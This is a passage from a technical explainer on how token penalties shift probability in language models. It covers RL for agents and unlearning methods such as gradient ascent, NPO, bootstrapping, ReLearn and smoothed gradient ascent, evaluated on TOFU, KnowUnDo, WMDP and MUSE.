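Suppose instead that an agent has three actions. It chooses the first 60 percent of the time, the second 30 percent and the third 10 percent. The first fails in 5 percent of cases, the second in 90 percent, and the third never fails. The average failure rate is 30 percent, so the logit of the first action rises by 0.15η, while that of the third rises by only 0.03η. A common action that sometimes fails can therefore become more likely for a while if another common action fails much more often.

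Liu and colleagues favour "gradient coupling" as the explanation. Successive prompts in ALFWorld differ by only one new observation, and the agent has few actions to choose from. A single gradient step on one prompt and action also shifted the probabilities of actions after other prompts, most strongly for the same action. Rewarding an action where it is useful can therefore make the agent more likely to repeat it where it is not.

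Whether the penalty can offset this depends on how likely the flawed action already is. The correction is qr(1 − q), where q is the action's probability, and it is largest at q = 0.5. With r = 0.2, it falls from 0.05 at that peak to 0.0095 when the agent chooses the action 95 percent of the time. A rise in q strengthens the correction until q reaches 0.5 and weakens it after that, so a steady leak from rewards elsewhere can then outweigh it. Liu and colleagues recommend starting reinforcement learning from a model that rarely takes such actions.

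They argue that weakening selected penalties, as Deng and colleagues do, works poorly for agents because good and bad attempts share so much text that sparing the shared tokens removes most of the useful penalty. Their method also trains the agent to state whether an action is good or bad. This is meant to separate the hidden states of good and bad actions, so that a reward for one has less effect on the other.

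## Unlearning: where suppressed text goes

Unlearning penalises text that the model has already learned, so the target tokens are usually very likely when training begins. Training then penalises the same text repeatedly, and the targets become unlikely if the suppression succeeds. In the terms used earlier, each target goes from a peak to a valley.

### From peak to valley

Many unlearning experiments use TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all the answers and then try to remove those about some of the authors. In one example from *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, the model gave the tokens of a memorised answer an average probability of 0.98 before unlearning.

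A token this likely is a peak, so the threshold is below zero and a small penalty raises the probability of every other token. The first penalties have little effect because each lowers the target's logit by only η(1 − p_y). Suppose "blue" has a probability of 0.98 after "The sky is", and the other four tokens share the remaining 0.02 in the same proportions as before. With η = 1, the first penalty lowers the probability of "blue" by only 0.0006. It takes more than 30 penalties to bring "blue" down to 0.80, but only about four more to make it a valley. From then on, each penalty squeezes probability toward "grey". Optimisers such as Adam rescale the gradient, which can shorten the slow start.

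Once the target is in the valley, gradient ascent still penalises it at full weight, while NPO's weight has shrunk.

### Likely responses gain first

To find out where the probability goes, *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* used beam search to collect alternative responses from the model before unlearning. It split them by probability into the top 20 percent, the next 40 percent and the bottom 40 percent, then tracked each group while the model unlearned a tenth of TOFU.

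Under both gradient ascent and NPO, the likely responses at first gained probability as the target lost it. They kept these gains under NPO, but under gradient ascent they later lost probability too, as the whole model broke down. It answered every question, including one about which city contains the Acropolis, by repeating the word "always".

The early rise fits the threshold rule, but the breakdown needs another explanation. When penalties act on one set of logits, they never change the order of the tokens they do not target, so "always" could not overtake a sensible alternative. In a network, however, penalties on hundreds of answers also change the logits in one another's contexts. Together they may lower most common words until a word that rarely appears in the forget set becomes the most likely. None of the experiments tested this.

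### Why an answer can survive in other words

After NPO, the model no longer gave its memorised answer about the language in which one author writes, but it still replied, "She mainly writes in English." The scores nevertheless suggested that unlearning had worked:

| Score (lower means more forgetting) | Before | After NPO |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the memorised answer | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE-L, overlap in wording | 1.00 | 0.20 |
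| Truth ratio, inverted | 0.63 | 0.34 |

The first score covers only one wording of the answer. ROUGE-L counts words that appear in the same order in both texts, so a short reply can score low even if it contains the one word that matters. The truth ratio compares the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers, but it also fell even when the model still gave the right answer. Gradient ascent made the model produce nonsense, which scored zero on all three measures.

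The softmax explains why probability moves toward tokens that were already likely, but whether those tokens lead to a paraphrase, a different answer or nonsense depends on what the model has learned. If training suppresses "English" after "writes her books in", the next most likely token could easily be "Chinese", which would change the answer.

The paraphrase probably survives because it differs from the memorised text from the first word, starting with "She" instead of the author's name, "Hsiao". None of the contexts after "She" occur in the penalised answer, so no penalty acts directly on "English" there.

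Likely responses can gain probability without squeezing. Suppose "She" is the most likely token after "Hsiao". If "Hsiao" lost probability and the other tokens shared it in proportion to their current probabilities, "She" would still gain the most. A rise in likely responses is therefore weak evidence of squeezing by itself. Squeezing also requires their probabilities to rise relative to those of less likely responses.

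*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* used Gemini 2.5 Flash to compare responses with the original answers, to test whether likely responses tend to be paraphrases. The most likely group of responses was closest in meaning to the original answers. After NPO, the model's answers were almost as close as that group, and closer than the answers of a model retrained without the forget set.

The judge's instructions were contradictory, though, because they defined a score of 5 as identical meaning but also labelled it a success at unlearning. The comparison above treats a high score as a sign of similar meaning, while a later comparison counts high scores in favour of the new methods. The sample answers are clearer evidence. After NPO, the model still answered a request for another book by one author with "The Village That Vanished", the same title as in the memorised answer.

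### Random tokens instead of paraphrases

*ReLearn* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports a different destination for the suppressed probability, based on the five most likely next tokens after unlearning on KnowUnDo, a dataset of invented private information. In Llama-2-7b-chat, where several tokens were likely before unlearning, NPO made the second most likely token the most likely, while gradient ascent moved probability to random tokens. In Gemma-2-2b-it, where one token had dominated, unlearning spread probability more evenly over random tokens.

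They explain the Llama results as a two-step process. Training first suppresses the top token, which promotes other likely tokens, and then suppresses those too. The loss keeps penalising the same text whichever token is now on top, so the second step does not follow directly from it. That step would require the penalties to spread between contexts.

The stage of training explains much of the disagreement in the evidence. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, gradient ascent first made likely responses more probable, and then the model broke down. If so, NPO would not have gone as far because its penalty fades. Some of the runs by Xu and colleagues also fit this explanation. The table shows results for Llama-2-7b-chat on KnowUnDo, including those for SURE, a method that updates only the parts of the network most relevant to the forget set. GPT-4o rated fluency on the forget questions from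 1 to 5.

| Method | Learning rate | Forgetting | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO, KL retain loss | 0.000005 | 0.82 | 4.65 |
| NPO, KL retain loss, SURE | 0.00001 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| NPO, standard retain loss | 0.00001 | 0.99 | 1.12 |
| NPO, standard retain loss, SURE | 0.000005 | 0.99 | 1.11 |

The KL retain loss keeps predictions on other text close to the original model's, while the standard retain loss trains on that text directly. With the KL loss and the lower learning rate, the NPO model still produced fluent text and revealed more of the answers. With SURE added and the learning rate doubled, it produced nonsense. SURE may not be the cause, because on TOFU it made almost no difference to NPO with the KL loss when the learning rate stayed the same. But the last row shows a collapse at the lower rate, so the strength of training cannot be the only factor.

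The shape of the starting distribution could also matter. If one token dominates and the others are about equally likely, a penalty on the dominant token spreads its probability almost evenly. A target becomes a valley when its probability falls below S/(1 + S), where S is the sum of the other tokens' squared shares of the remaining probability. With a thousand equally likely alternatives, S is 0.001, so the target has to fall to about 0.001 before squeezing begins. This would fit the Gemma results. However, the memorised TOFU answers also had very peaked distributions, and there the likely responses gained. An even spread therefore requires the remaining tokens to have similar probabilities, as well as a single peak.

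The measurements also differ in what they can detect. Beam search on the original model finds sensible responses, so tracking only those responses would not reveal that "always always" had replaced them. A list of the top five tokens can reveal random tokens, but it does not show what happened to whole paraphrases. "Random" is also ambiguous, because it can describe either which token is most likely or how evenly the probability is spread.

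After gradient ascent or NPO, Llama often answered KnowUnDo questions with "at" repeated many times. Xu and colleagues sampled from the five most likely tokens at a temperature of 0.7, so a nearly even distribution should have produced a mixture of tokens. The repetition suggests that the model had concentrated its probability on an odd token instead of spreading it, at least once "at" had appeared a few times. The repeated "always" in the other study is weaker evidence of this, because greedy decoding picks the top token however small its lead.

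Perplexity does not resolve the question, because the reported scores probably do not measure the model's confidence in its own samples. Xu and colleagues describe perplexity as a measure of that confidence, in which case the repeated "at", which scored 1.22, would have an average probability of 0.82 per token. But some of Gemma's scores exceed a billion, while even a uniform guess over its roughly 256,000 tokens would score only about 256,000.

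The studies therefore do not establish when probability moves to paraphrases and when it moves to random tokens. The stage of training is the most promising explanation, but the studies also used different models, datasets and training settings. A direct test would track the same answers through one training run and record the full next-token distribution, its entropy and the probabilities of known paraphrases.

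### Penalising the model's own alternatives

*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* proposes to penalise likely alternatives along with the original answer. It calls this bootstrapping and offers two versions. BS-T works on tokens. At each position it gives weight 1 − λ to the target and divides the remaining λ among the k most likely tokens, in proportion to their probabilities. The change to the logits is

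Δz = η(p − (1 − λ)e_y − λq)

where q contains the probabilities of the top k tokens, rescaled to add up to one. (The paper's proof differentiates a loss with the opposite sign, but its final formula for the non-target tokens is right for the unlearning loss.)

Under BS-T, the logit of a likely token other than the target changes by η p_i(1 − λ/P_k), where P_k is the total probability of the top k tokens, so it falls only if λ is greater than P_k. The best settings in a test on Llama 3.1 8B were λ = 0.2 and k = 10. With these settings, if the top ten tokens hold 0.95 of the probability, the logits of the likely alternatives still rise 79 percent as much as under gradient ascent, and the target's logit falls about a fifth less. When the top k tokens hold nearly all the probability, BS-T is almost the same as gradient ascent with a smaller step.

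BS-S samples whole responses from the model and penalises those too. This applies penalties in contexts that occur only in paraphrases of the original answer, such as "She mainly writes in". But equal penalties on ordinary samples from the current model cancel out on average, as shown earlier. To push likely tokens down on average, BS-S has to sample them more often than their probabilities imply, for instance by using a low temperature. The method is designed to favour high-confidence responses, and it controls the temperature.

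Both versions steadily lowered the probabilities of the original answers and of the likely alternatives. The next table gives scores for Llama 3.1 8B on TOFU. Each score averages forgetting and general usefulness in a way that penalises a low value of either. GradDiff is gradient ascent with positive steps on the retain set, and the other unlearning methods also use a retain loss.

| Method | Forget 10% | Forget 5% | Forget 1% |
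|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| NPO | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| BS-T | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| BS-S | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

BS-S did best among the unlearning methods, but in the 10 percent setting it beat NPO by only 0.01. With NPO as its loss, it scored 0.63, the same as NPO alone. This is surprising if unpenalised paraphrases are NPO's main weakness, although the combined score may not reflect them well. BS-T's large lead over GradDiff is also hard to explain, because BS-T's direct change to the logits is small.

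The results on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, are more favourable. Either version cut Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the biology questions from 64 percent to 26 percent, and NPO cut it to 27 percent. Guessing would give about 25 percent. The bootstrapped models kept more general knowledge than NPO did. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the original model scored 58 percent, BS-S 54 percent, BS-T 52 percent and NPO 44 percent. RMU, which disturbs the model's hidden states, scored slightly higher than the bootstrapped models on MMLU, at 55 percent, but left biology accuracy at 29 percent.

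The sample answers show how unlearning can still go wrong. When asked about the author's language, the BS-T model answered with a "Taiwanese dialect", while the BS-S model gave a long and partly garbled reply. When asked whether another author's books existed in other languages, both still answered yes, although neither listed the languages. On the MUSE benchmark's Harry Potter task, both versions reduced the scores for memorised text and facts to zero, whereas a retrained model scored 0.14 and 0.30. Their score for other knowledge fell from 0.69 before unlearning to 0.39.

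### Choosing the destination

Xu and colleagues' method, ReLearn, avoids negative steps. A language model writes vague replacements for the sensitive answers, such as "Fans can reach out through conventional electronic communication channels" in place of an email address. The target model then trains on these replacements together with retained and general text. A positive step on a replacement lowers the logits of likely competing tokens the most, so the old answer becomes less likely and the training data determine what replaces it.

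On KnowUnDo, ReLearn's forgetting score was 0.88, compared with 0.99 for NPO with the standard retain loss. This score counts an answer as forgotten if it omits most of the key names and details or contradicts the reference. ReLearn kept 74% of the answers it was supposed to retain, while NPO kept 45%. ReLearn's answers to the forget questions scored 4.94 out of 5 for fluency.

ReLearn was also more robust. When Xu and colleagues stored the unlearned models' weights in a less precise number format, NPO's forgetting score dropped by 18.2 percent and gradient ascent's by 9.7 percent, while ReLearn's rose by 1.4 percent. The NPO and gradient ascent models evidently still contained some of the suppressed information, since such a small change to the weights could not have put it back.

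### Smoothing over whole texts

Pang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning*, combine negative steps with positive ones. Ordinary label smoothing moves some of the training weight from the correct class to the others. Smoothed Gradient Ascent (SGA) applies the idea to K texts, one to forget and K − 1 safe ones. With smoothing rate r, the weights are:

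- forget text: −(1 − r(K − 1)/K)
- each safe text: −r/K

Negative weights penalize a text and positive weights reward it. Setting r = 0 gives gradient ascent. With K = 5 and r = −2, the forget text has a weight of −2.6 and each safe text has a weight of +0.4. The paper's equations are inconsistent about the sign of r, but in this version negative values of r reward the safe texts, which fits the paper's finding that negative values often worked best.

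The weights on the texts always add up to −1, so if all the texts shared a context, the term ηp that causes squeezing would be as large as under gradient ascent. Negative rates would also push the safe tokens up directly and push the forgotten one down harder. But the texts seldom share a context for long. On TOFU the safe texts are mostly answers to similar questions from the retain set, so their influence comes mainly through the model's shared parameters.

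Pang and colleagues tested SGA on the smallest TOFU task, which removes 1 percent of the data. They measured forgetting by the p-value of a test that compares the model with one trained only on the retain set. A higher value means the two are harder to tell apart. For OPT-2.7B, the p-value rose from 0.05 with gradient ascent to 0.40 with the best smoothing rate. For Phi-1.5B it rose from 0.05 to 0.10, and for Llama2-7B it stayed at 0.007. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the safe texts instead, Llama2-7B reached 0.27, but the best score for Phi-1.5B fell to 0.007.

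SGA reduced the damage from gradient ascent but did not reliably prevent it. On a Harry Potter task, gradient ascent raised Llama2-7B's perplexity on ordinary text from 9.0 to 47.3, while SGA with r = −0.4 raised it only to 11.5. But OPT-2.7B's perplexity was still about 670,000 after SGA with r = −2, up from 15.6 before unlearning. On MUSE-News, which uses BBC articles, the score for knowledge the model should have kept was 55.2 before unlearning, 0 after gradient ascent and 1.9 after SGA.
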